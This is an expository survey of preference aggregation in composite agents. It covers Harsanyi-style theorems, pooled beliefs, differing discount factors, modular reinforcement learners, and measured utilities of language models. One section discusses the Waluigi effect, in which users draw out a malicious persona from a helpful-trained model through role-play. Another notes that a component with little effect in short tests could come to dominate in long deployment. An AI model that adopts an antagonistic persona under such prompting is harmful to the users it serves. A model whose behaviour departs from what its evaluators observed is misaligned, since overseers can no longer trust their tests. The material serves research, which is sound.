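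Dietrich proves that geometric pooling is the only way out on these terms. He assumes that the group has subjective expected utility, that its preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, and that they change by Bayes' rule when all the members learn the same thing. He uses a very weak Pareto condition, which requires the group to respect a shared indifference only if the members have the same beliefs about everything. If the members' values stay fixed and there is at least one state that no member rules out, these conditions hold exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability for each state s is proportional to

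p1(s)^b1 × p2(s)^b2 × ... × pn(s)^bn,

where the exponents are zero or more and add up to one. The theorem fails when there are exactly two states, because any real news then settles which state is the true one, and linear pooling also passes. With a single state there is nothing to disagree about, and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

The exponents are separate from the weights on utilities, so a component can strongly influence what the whole agent expects while having little influence on what it wants. A designer might well give this role to a robot's most reliable forecaster.

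But geometric pooling depends on how finely one divides the states. Merging the gentlemen's states 2 and 3 into a single state in which the second gentleman wins lowers the group's probability that the first wins from 0.504 to exactly 0.5. Linear pooling gives 0.5 with either division.

Neither method is a substitute for knowing why the components believe what they do. In an example from Mongin's paper on spurious unanimity, two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and tell nobody its colour. If 10 per cent of the balls are white and the rest are black, and both people draw a white one, each thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person would have to have drawn a white ball too. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.1, but their combined information makes it certain that the number is even. Geometric pooling also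 gives 0.1 if one applies it only to "even" and "odd". It gives the right answer if one applies it to all four combinations of draws, because each person has ruled out the combinations in which their own ball is black, which leaves only "both white".

For reasons like these, some results determine the whole's values but leave its beliefs open. *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato 2022) applies the Pareto condition only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as evidence comes in, and shows that the whole's utility is still a weighted sum. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante 2024) reaches the same conclusion using events on which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. People may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, for example, but if their beliefs are spread smoothly over a range, they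 will all think its sixth decimal place is about equally likely to be any digit. Pivato and Tchouante argue that one theorem should not be expected to solve both the ethical problem of what to want and the evidential problem of what to believe.

### What this means within one agent

A composite agent meets the premise of shared beliefs if its components all rely on one world model, the part of the agent that predicts the results of its actions. For example, a single network in the household robot might predict whether guests will come and how each job will turn out, while the speed and tidiness components only score the predicted results. Both components then use the same probabilities. The premise holds even if those probabilities are badly wrong, because it requires only that the components agree on them.

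Components that have separate predictors, or that were trained in different situations, may not meet the premise. If one component was trained mostly on weekdays and another mostly at weekends, they could easily assign different probabilities to guests coming. Their disagreement would resemble the urn case more than the cake case, since each would have evidence that the other lacks. The remedy is to combine the evidence, for example by training one predictor on all the days, without changing the weights on the components' values.

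Betting makes more sense for principals than for components. Critch and Russell want to make a shared AI system attractive to parties who could each build their own, and it helps that every party expects to win. Components usually cannot leave, so they don't need this incentive. If a robot settled bets between its components, its values would drift towards those of the best forecaster, but a component shouldn't have more influence over how tidy the house should be just because it is good at predicting guests. The exception is an agent whose components can bargain and block each other's plans, because they might agree only on terms that include a bet.

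A learned agent may not do any of this on purpose. Suppose each component scores every available plan by the utility it expects under its own forecast, and the agent adds up the current scores. Before the cake arrives, the bet scores 27 + 27 = 54 and an even split scores 40, so the agent plans to bet. If the cake turns out to be red, giving it all to Alice scores 30 and splitting it scores 40, so the agent splits it. The agent would pay to commit itself to the bet beforehand, then pay again to get out of it once the cake arrived.

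The table shows how these possibilities lead to different behaviour in the cake example, with Alice and Bob as the two components. Where the whole combines both, they start with equal weights.

| The whole | Preferred plan beforehand | Red cake | Green cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Alice alone | All to Alice | All to Alice | All to Alice |
| Settles bets | Bet on the colour | All to Alice | All to Bob |
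| Pools forecasts, keeps its weights | Even split | Even split | Even split |
| Adds up current scores | Bet on the colour | Even split | Even split |

An observer of a real agent could mistake a settled bet for a component whose values depend on the circumstances. A robot that becomes tidier when guests arrive may be settling a bet between its components, or it may have a tidiness component that cares more about a tidy house on those days. The robot's later behaviour helps to tell the two apart. Suppose it settles bets, and each day its tidiness component gives guests a probability of 2/3 while its speed component gives them 1/3. Each day with guests then doubles the weight of tidiness relative to speed, and each day without them halves it. Ten days in a row with guests multiply this ratio by 1,024, which also affects jobs that have nothing to do with guests. If the robot instead goes back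 to its old trade-off as soon as the guests leave, it is not settling bets.

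## Components that discount the future at different rates

Components can agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much the future matters. Reinforcement learning usually represents this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward r that arrives in t days adds γ^t × r to the value of a plan, so a reward of 1 in ten days is worth 0.35 today with a factor of 0.9, but 0.001 with a factor of 0.5. The factor can describe an agent's impatience. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that it can also account for the chance that the task ends early, and that it makes learning more stable by shrinking the errors that distant rewards cause.

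An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences today about tomorrow's choices agree with the preferences it will have tomorrow. A constant discount factor guarantees this, because bringing two future rewards a day closer divides both values by γ and leaves their order unchanged. Harsanyi's theorem does not require dynamic consistency, since it concerns one ranking at one time. But an agent that acts repeatedly has a ranking every day, and Pitis shows that these rankings can conflict even if every component is dynamically consistent.

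### The procrastinator

His example is a person who keeps putting off work to play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to her play component, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to her work component, which has a discount factor of 0.9. Neither component gets any value from the other activity, and she adds the two components' values with equal weights.

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Sum |
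|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

She values playing today at 0.5 and working today at 0.3. But today she values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. She therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. Every morning she again compares 0.5 with 0.3, so she always plays, which she ranked last of the four plans on the first day.

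On each of these mornings she satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Always playing gives her play component 1.00, the most it can get, so it would gain nothing from an agreement that ended the procrastination.

### Why the discount factors must match

Pitis proves that no way of combining components meets all of these conditions:

- The components and the whole satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency.
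- The whole satisfies Pareto indifference.
- The whole has preferences whatever the components' preferences are, including when their discount factors differ.
- Every component can make a difference to the whole's preferences, so no weight is zero.

The theorem also assumes that preferences do not depend on the past and that there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

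The proof compares two plans that begin with the same action and differ only from tomorrow on. Let D1 and D2 be the differences between the plans' values for two components, as measured tomorrow. Today's reward is the same under both plans, so today the differences are γ1D1 and γ2D2. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference for the whole today is

w1γ1D1 + w2γ2D2.

Dynamic consistency gives the whole a discount factor γ of its own. Tomorrow's difference for the whole is w1D1 + w2D2, so today's difference must also equal

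γ(w1D1 + w2D2).

We can choose the plans so that tomorrow the first component is indifferent between them and the second is not. Then D1 is zero, and the two expressions are equal only if γ2 = γ. Swapping the components' roles gives γ1 = γ. For the procrastinator, γ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9. Discount factors that vary with the situation and the action do not remove this contradiction, because the proof already allows for them.

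### Groups with different time preferences

Economists first met this problem in groups. In the 1960s Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noticed how hard it is to find one discount rate for a society whose members have different ones. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2011, published in a journal in 2015) gives the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose by adding up their utilities. Ten units of utility for each of them today are worth 20 in total, and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

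Any weighted sum with fixed weights shows this present bias if the members share a utility function but at least two with positive weight have different discount factors. The further off a choice is, the more closely the sum follows the most patient member. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). Economists often use this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe present-biased people. Jackson and Yariv suggest that people may be inconsistent because they too combine several motives.

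The problem extends beyond sums. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a smooth collective utility function respects unanimity and is consistent in their sense, it must use a single member's discount factor. If all the factors differ, that member is a dictator. They compare this result to Mongin's theorem about conflicting beliefs, with dates replacing states and discount factors replacing probabilities.

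But Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that their definition of consistency also requires time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future prospects the same way on every date. Without time invariance, a group can stick to its plans and still give every member some weight, if it changes the weights over time. On day t, each member's weight must be proportional to its initial weight multiplied by its discount factor to the power t.

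There is some evidence that households behave like this. In a 2014 study of household consumption, Abi Adams and colleagues rejected fixed weights with a common discount factor, but found considerable support for consistent preferences with changing weights. In a laboratory experiment by Jackson and Yariv, about three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the participants made one-off choices, so the experiment could not show whether they would later have changed their minds.

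### A whole that remembers

Pitis derives the same changing weights for components. The procrastinator starts with a weight of 1 on both play and work. After the first day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Playing is now worth 0.25 and working 0.27, as she calculated the day before, so she works as planned.

This solution requires memory. In standard reinforcement learning the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action, so at least one optimal policy needs no memory. The procrastinator is in the same situation every morning, so a policy of playing once and then working must depend on what she did before. The whole needs to store only one extra number per component, rather than its entire history. This number is the running product of that component's discount factors, each divided by the whole's. The theorem does not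 determine the whole's own discount factor, and Pitis regards the choice as a normative question.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) prove in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that when the discount factors are constant, an agent that counts its steps can always achieve the highest total discounted value. They describe a hotel that earns each of its two owners $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million and a year's income, then raise their yearly income to $6 million each. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their total discounted value is $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never expand, and $14.11 million if they expand after two years. If their agent recalculates every year without keeping track of time, it always decides to wait two more years, and the hotel never expands. Finding the best policy without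 memory is NP-hard, whereas finding the best policy with a step counter takes only polynomial time unless the discount factors are extremely close.

A whole with memory satisfies the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, but its weights depend on what has happened before. Millner and Heal show that these changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on lifetime utility, which includes the past and discounts everything from the first day. The departure from Harsanyi is therefore smaller than it seems, since his weights then apply to complete histories, as seen from that day.

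The drawback is that the first day's preferences decide everything later. After ten days, the weight of work relative to play has grown by a factor of 1.8^10, or about 357. Pakhnin (2021) describes an extreme economic version in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. In a standard growth model, every efficient allocation eventually leaves all the consumption to the most patient person, even if the others are only slightly less patient. Bahmani and colleagues' agent likewise ends up following the most patient party's favourite policy and consults the others only to break ties. The change can be slow, though. In one of their examples, with discount factors of 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 steps.

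Whether this is unfair depends on whether past benefits should count. Millner and Heal imagine twins who share an inheritance equally at 60. Ada spends her share, and Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a planner with fixed weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would presumably side with Bertha, and by the same reasoning the play component has already received its benefits. But Pitis thinks preferences change over time, and that later decision makers should not have to carry out their predecessors' wishes forever.

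His compromise, historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back to their current starting values after each step. The parameter η sets how much of the accumulated change remains. He tests it on a procrastinator who gradually comes to value occasional play more than daily play. With η = 0, she plays for the first five days, and her whole course of action has a value of 2.635 under the first day's preferences. With η = 1, the value is 3.200, but she never plays again after the first day. With η = 0.98, she plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day, and the value is 3.198. This setting comes close to dynamic consistency without binding her permanently to the first day's preferences.

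### One discount factor for everyone

A designer can also avoid the conflict by giving all the components the same discount factor. The whole then satisfies every premise with constant weights, but only with respect to the adjusted components. For the procrastinator, under any common factor, play scores 0.5 and work 0.3 every day, so she plays forever and never changes her plan. If work instead gets more than 5/3 times the weight of play, she works forever. No weights make playing once and then working the single best plan.

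Averaging the components' discount factors can violate even their unanimous preferences. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, one member has a factor of 0 and cares only about the first day, and another has a factor of 1 and counts all days equally. Compared with a constant income, a plan pays ε more on the first day, 6ε less on the second and 6ε more on the third. Both members value the change at ε, but a whole with the average factor, 1/2, values it at ε − 3ε + 1.5ε = −0.5ε and rejects it.

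This example needs three days. Billot and Qu (2025), in *Stationary altruism and time consistency*, prove that a society can be consistent without a dictator if it applies the Pareto condition only to comparisons that involve two periods. Its discount factor is then a weighted average of its members' factors. If the condition also covers longer periods, the society becomes more patient about more distant choices, as Constantine and Patience do. Averaging also works when each option is a single reward on a known date. But if the date is uncertain, consistency again requires a dictator, according to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021).

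### Living with changes of plan

The remaining option is to keep the original components and constant weights and accept that plans will change. Each day's ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but the sequence of choices can leave every component worse off. Suppose Constantine and Patience are due to receive ten units each tomorrow. A trader offers to replace these with 15 each a day later, for a fee of 0.1 each today. They accept, since 13.35 − 0.2 is more than 13. The next day the trader offers ten each immediately in place of the 15, for another 0.1 each, and they accept again because 20 − 0.2 is more than 19.5. Each ends up with the original ten units, minus two fees.

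An agent can try to anticipate such reversals by looking for an equilibrium, a policy it will not want to abandon on any later day, given what it will do afterwards. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) takes this approach for a company whose shareholders discount dividends at different rates. Foresight alone doesn't help the procrastinator, because she prefers play to work today whatever she expects to do tomorrow. She could follow the rule "work as long as I have always worked, otherwise play forever", since breaking it would reduce her total from 3.00 to 1.00, but this rule, too, requires memory. Equilibria are also harder to learn. In a portfolio problem, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) found that both the learned policy and its estimated value varied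 much more than under ordinary discounting.

### Values learned over different horizons

A household robot could acquire components with different time horizons if its owner rewarded speed after every job and tidiness only after a monthly inspection. Its designers might also have chosen the discount factors to keep learning stable, and then the components' patience would be weak evidence of what anyone wanted the robot to value. Further training on one reward with one discount factor would push the robot towards consistency, but at the trainer's discount rate, which might not suit its components.

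If the robot adds up its components' current valuations and keeps no record, its plans will be more patient than its behaviour. If its components discount like work and play, the patient component's weight relative to the other is 357 times as large in a choice about ten days from now as in the same choice about today. An evaluator who asks what the robot will do next week may therefore get a sincere answer that turns out to be false, even if every component is consistent.

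A robot that keeps its plans will gradually come under the control of its most patient component, even without further training. The impatient components have little reason to resist at the start, since they barely care about the distant future. Giving the patient component a small initial weight only delays the change. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, a patient component that starts with a thousandth of the other's weight overtakes it in 12 steps. With factors of 0.999 and 0.99, this takes about 760 steps. A value that hardly affects behaviour in short tests could therefore dominate in a long deployment.

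How far the weights shift depends on how long the system's record lasts. A system that starts every task with an empty memory returns to its initial weights each time. Pitis considers a similar scheme in which the weights reset every N steps, so the procrastinator plays once every N days. Clearing the memory more often gives the short-horizon component more influence over what the system does.

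## Composite agents that have been built or measured

Engineers have been building agents like the imaginary household robot for more than twenty years. Their designers know what the components are, so anyone can check whether the agent follows its components' preferences when they all agree. Language models don't come with a list of components, and most experiments on them have tested only whether the model as a whole has consistent preferences.

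### Agents that add up their components' values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds a complex agent from simple subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent reports a Q-value for every available action, which is the total discounted reward it expects if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

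A Q-value depends on what the agent will do later, so each subagent has to predict the agent's behaviour. Q-learning, a standard method, trains each subagent as if it will choose every later action itself, whereas Sarsa trains it on the actions the agent actually takes. Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa subagents lead to the best policy for the whole agent, while Q-learning subagents lead to a worse one.

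Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of what goes wrong. An agent stands between two goals. Reaching one of them rewards the first component, reaching the other rewards the second, and either ends the task. The agent can also wait. If each reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, Q-learning components report these values:

| Action | First component | Second component | Sum |
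|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the first goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the second goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent waits, and because nothing has changed at the next step, it waits again and never reaches either goal. Each component values waiting at 0.9 because it expects to take control at the next step, but these forecasts cannot both be right. Waiting forever gives neither component any reward, while a coin flip between the goals would give each an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that adds up its components' values can therefore choose an option that is worse for both if those values rest on incompatible forecasts.

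This can be fixed by having every component base its value estimates on what the whole agent will do. If the agent will head for the first goal at the next step, waiting is worth 0.9 to the first component and 0 to the second, so the agent does better to go at once. Learning this way is equivalent to training a single learner on the summed reward if every component observes the whole situation, but it may never settle if each observes only part of it. In a simplified version of the game Ms. Pac-Man, Laroche and colleagues found that the two methods scored about the same until they added noise, which made the components whose estimates assumed they would take control very unstable.

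With the repair, the whole agent maximises the sum of its components' expected rewards, so it meets Harsanyi's premises by design. The designer still has to choose the weights, and can easily do so by accident. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) studied a simulated rabbit with two components. One receives 1 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 at every other step, and the other receives −1 when a wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 at every other step. They then multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, as if a different programmer had written it. This left the component's preferences unchanged but made its weight in the sum ten times as large, and the rabbit did worse.

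Simpkins and Isbell measured the rabbit's success with a separate score of 1 for a step with food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. This score equals 0.5 plus 5/11 of the sum of the original rewards, so the original agent was already maximising it, while the rescaled agent was maximising something else. With three outcomes and two affinely independent components, any score is a weighted sum of the components plus a constant, so only the equality of the weights depended on the numbers that Simpkins and Isbell chose.

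Their own design avoids the problem of scales. An arbitrator with its own reward function learns which component to put in charge in each situation, and the rabbit does equally well whatever scale the wolf component uses. But the designer has to write a reward function for the whole agent, and that function need not follow the components' preferences even where they agree. Like random dictatorship, the arbitrator also cannot choose a compromise that no component ranks first.

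Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 result by Bhat and colleagues, based on Arrow's theorem, that no arbitrator can have all of five desirable properties when there are at least three actions. It would have to work for every set of components, respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives, ignore the components' scales and avoid a dictator. A weighted sum fails to ignore the components' scales.

Splitting an agent's reward into parts can also help people understand its decisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues divide rewards into types that are meaningful to people, then use the trade-offs among those types to explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

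### One learner or several

Separate components may also learn better than a single learner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests this with an agent that must keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to a target of 5. The levels start at 0.5 and fall slowly. The agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner, and sees only the squares around it. It must learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

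In the modular version, each need has its own neural network, which learns Q-values from a reward for bringing that need closer to its target. The agent adds up the four sets of Q-values. In the other version, a single network learns from one reward that combines all four needs. Both versions have about 1.09 million parameters.

The single learner needed a long initial period of random exploration to do well, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the components explore for one another, since an agent that goes to find water also learns what lies near it. Halfway through some runs, they fixed one of the levels at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The single learner lost control of the other three levels without clearly recovering, while the modular agent kept them steady.

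The networks in the modular agent are Q-learners, so each estimates the value of an action as if it will choose all later actions itself. The agent still did well, perhaps because the discount factor was only 0.5, which gives later rewards less weight.

The two versions also had slightly different goals. Each component's penalty is the squared distance from its target, so two needs that are both off by 2 have a total penalty of 8. The single learner's penalty is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of those distances, which for the same two needs is √32, or about 5.66. When only one need is off by 2, the penalty is 4 in both versions.

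One coin flip leaves either both needs off by 2 or neither, and another leaves exactly one of them off by 2. Each component has an expected penalty of 2 either way. The single learner's expected penalty is 2.83 for the first and 4 for the second, so it prefers the first and violates Pareto indifference. Dulberg and colleagues scored both agents by the total distance from the targets, which adds up the needs separately, as the modular agent does. Some of the modular agent's advantage could therefore come from its goal instead of its structure.

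The journal paper that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports similar benefits in a wider range of simulated environments. Modular agents explored without added randomness and coped with changes in their surroundings and a growing number of needs. The paper suggests that this may explain why people have often described themselves as having several selves. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the work as extending earlier models of bodily needs to subagents that compete over each action.

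### Language models as pools of distributions

These agents always or nearly always choose the action with the highest total. A language model usually draws its next word at random from a probability distribution, and Lee and colleagues base their model on this. In it, utilities are logarithms of probabilities, and they assume the weighted sum rather than derive it.

Softmax, the last step in most language models, then turns the summed utility U back into a distribution by making the probability of each outcome o proportional to e^U(o). When the weights add up to one, the result is logarithmic pooling, the formula Dietrich derived for combining beliefs. The utility of the whole is the logarithm of the pooled probability. It equals the weighted sum of the components' utilities plus a constant, so Harsanyi's formula holds exactly. The same is true of any network that adds several sets of scores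 before applying softmax, if each set is treated as a component of this kind.

Lee and colleagues ask when components benefit from such a merger. A component gains if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose two components with equal weights choose among three greetings:

| | First component | Second component | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
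| Hello | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.90 |
| Howdy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Greetings | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Expected utility of each component | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.360 | −0.417 |

The logarithmic pool moves some probability from the greetings on which the components disagree to the one they both favour, and both gain. Both components lose under linear pooling, which averages the probabilities.

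Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there are always sets of components that all gain from logarithmic pooling. In other sets, at least one component loses no matter what weights are used. Even when every component gains, a part within one of them may lose.

With only two outcomes, two different components can never merge so that one gains and the other does not lose. Suppose the only greetings are "hello" and "howdy", and the second component gives "hello" a higher probability than the first does. The pool's probability of "hello" is then above the first component's and below the second's. The first component avoids a loss only if its own probability of "hello" is at least 1/2, and the second only if its own is at most 1/2. These conditions cannot both hold, because the second component's probability is higher.

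Under linear pooling, if one component gains, another loses, however many outcomes there are. A component's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus a penalty that is never negative. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The pool is a weighted average of the components' distributions, so its entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs. The weighted sum of the gains therefore cannot be positive.

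The theory does not help an observer find the components. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in which every outcome has a positive probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of different components. With two components, one can choose the first freely and then calculate the second. The household robot's choices likewise did not determine its components.

The whole's choices also differ from those of an ordinary utility maximiser. Both components in the table rank "hello" first, so an agent that maximised their summed utility would always output "hello". The logarithmic pool outputs something else about 8 per cent of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding independent random noise to every option's score and choosing the option with the highest result. The temperature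 setting determines the amount of noise, and near zero the model picks the option with the highest original score. Harsanyi's formula can therefore describe a model's scores exactly even though some of the model's choices go against a preference that all its components share.

### Benevolent and antagonistic personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, named after the malicious double of the video game character Luigi. After developers train a language model to be helpful, users sometimes find it easier to make the model do the opposite, often through role-play. In the theory, Luigi is a component that favours benevolent outcomes, and a Waluigi is any component that opposes it.

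Developers often keep a model's overall distribution close to what it was, to preserve its abilities. If they increase Luigi's weight under this constraint, either components similar to Luigi lose weight or a Waluigi gains it. For example, suppose Waluigi pulls in exactly the opposite direction to Luigi, half as strongly, and a third component is indifferent between all outcomes. If Luigi gains 0.1 in weight, Waluigi gains 0.2 and the indifferent component loses 0.3, the model's distribution does not change. But a prompt that brings out Waluigi might now have a stronger effect.

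The indifferent component matters because the weights must add up to one. Lee and colleagues also describe an impossible simpler case, with only one Waluigi and no other component losing weight, in which the weights would add up to more than one. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise in this case if the model changes little enough. The argument also doesn't apply if developers let the model's behaviour move far enough towards Luigi's, or if they take the extra weight from similar components.

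Another theorem covers the case where developers want to make a bad outcome less likely but can change the model only slightly. To a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi on purpose and then suppressing it reduces the probability of that outcome more than strengthening Luigi alone. Developers would have to find the Waluigi before using this result, but Lee and colleagues say that their personas need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained model.

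### Preferences over lotteries in language models

Lee and colleagues assign utilities to their components, but applying Harsanyi's theorem also requires evidence that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected such evidence on a large scale for whole language models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question with the options reversed, then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

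Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, inferred from a model's choices, with the expected utility of its possible outcomes. The average gap was smaller in models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This held for lotteries with stated probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and for uncertain events, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election. For the uncertain events, the correlation between MMLU score and gap was −0.68.

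The models also acted on these utilities to some extent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and other sums up to five years later, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. This would fit a composite agent, because Jackson and Yariv showed that groups of people with different constant discount factors produce such curves. However, a single component with hyperbolic preferences would make the same choices.

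The main criticism is that these utilities may describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others.

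Promising a preferred outcome did not lead to better work. Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome the prompt had promised. They chose the work done for a preferred outcome in 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the models to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations.

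The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the promised outcomes did affect them, because their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A utility function fitted to one kind of choice may therefore not describe the agent's other behaviour, whereas Harsanyi's theorem requires a single ranking that covers all of it.

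Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on a narrower kind of choice, picking one investment from a menu that gave the average return and standard deviation of each. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive and changed smoothly as the numbers changed, and the models avoided investments that were worse in both respects. All twelve were averse to risk, but to different degrees.

Changing the order of the options or adding a clearly inferior third one altered how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Rescaling the components' utilities for each menu would have a similar effect. These shifts are different from violations of the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. Buchanan and Foster found that they affect a model's choices only when it is close to indifferent. This makes Pareto indifference harder to test, because the test depends on recognising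 when the model is indifferent.

*Sparks of Rationality* tested all four expected-utility axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. One such model, Qwen3-4B, chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. But a prompt telling it to act afraid was enough to make it almost never gamble. When the experimenters instead induced fear by adding a vector to the model's activations, its choices shifted more gradually.

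The paper's examples also show that a hypothetical choice may mean little. When a larger version of the model was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that it was indifferent because it could not receive money, and then chose the $30.

Developers can also train a model to have particular preferences. Buchanan and Foster gave an open model chosen levels of risk aversion and found that its later choices matched them closely. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) supplies the utilities in the prompt and trains models to apply them consistently across eight equivalent wordings of each problem. So a model's consistency may come from deliberate training rather than from the pressure to avoid waste that coherence arguments describe.

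### How to test a given agent

All these experiments measure the preferences of whole models. Testing whether an agent fits Harsanyi's theorem would also require measuring the preferences of its components, in four steps.

The first step is to identify the components without using the choices that the theorem is supposed to explain. This is easy in an agent with separate Q-values. In a language model, a researcher might look for internal activations that affect one kind of value without affecting the others. Vectors like those that induced fear in Qwen3 are possible tools, but a vector that changes behaviour is not necessarily a component with preferences of its own.

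The second step is to find out how each component ranks lotteries by isolating its influence, for example by suppressing the other components, and offering it choices with known probabilities. The researcher should also check that the component's utility for a lottery equals the expected utility of its outcomes. Without this check, a failure of the weighted sum could be due to the component rather than the whole agent.

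Third, one could elicit the composite agent's utilities and fit a weighted sum of the components' utilities to them. A good fit would be informative if there are many more outcomes than components. It would be more convincing if weights fitted to half of the outcomes also predicted the composite agent's utilities for the other half.

Fourth, the researcher can use whatever part of the whole agent's utility the weighted sum leaves unexplained to construct two lotteries between which every component is indifferent, as in Hänni's proof, and then test whether the whole agent prefers one. Such a preference would violate Pareto indifference, and Nascimento's bound would then give a minimum distance between the whole agent's utility function and the nearest weighted sum.

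Measurement errors limit what this last step can show. Suppose the components have weights of 2 and 1, and the researcher knows only that each component's expected utilities for the two lotteries differ by at most 0.05. The whole's utilities could then differ by up to 0.15 without violating Pareto indifference. The whole's choices are also noisy, so the researcher would need roughly 800 answers to tell a model that picks one lottery 55 per cent of the time from one that picks it half the time. In open models, the researcher can save time by reading the scores directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. The researcher should also reorder and reword the options to see how much the preference changes when the lotteries stay the same.

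None of the language-model experiments described here includes the first step. Without it, the other three prove little, because a researcher who may add components afterwards can always remove the remainder. It would make sense to test the methods first on an agent whose components are known. For example, one team could train two copies of an open model to have different attitudes to risk, add their scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and give the combined model to researchers who don't know how it was made. If those researchers could not recover the components and weights, there would be little reason to trust the same methods on an ordinary language model.
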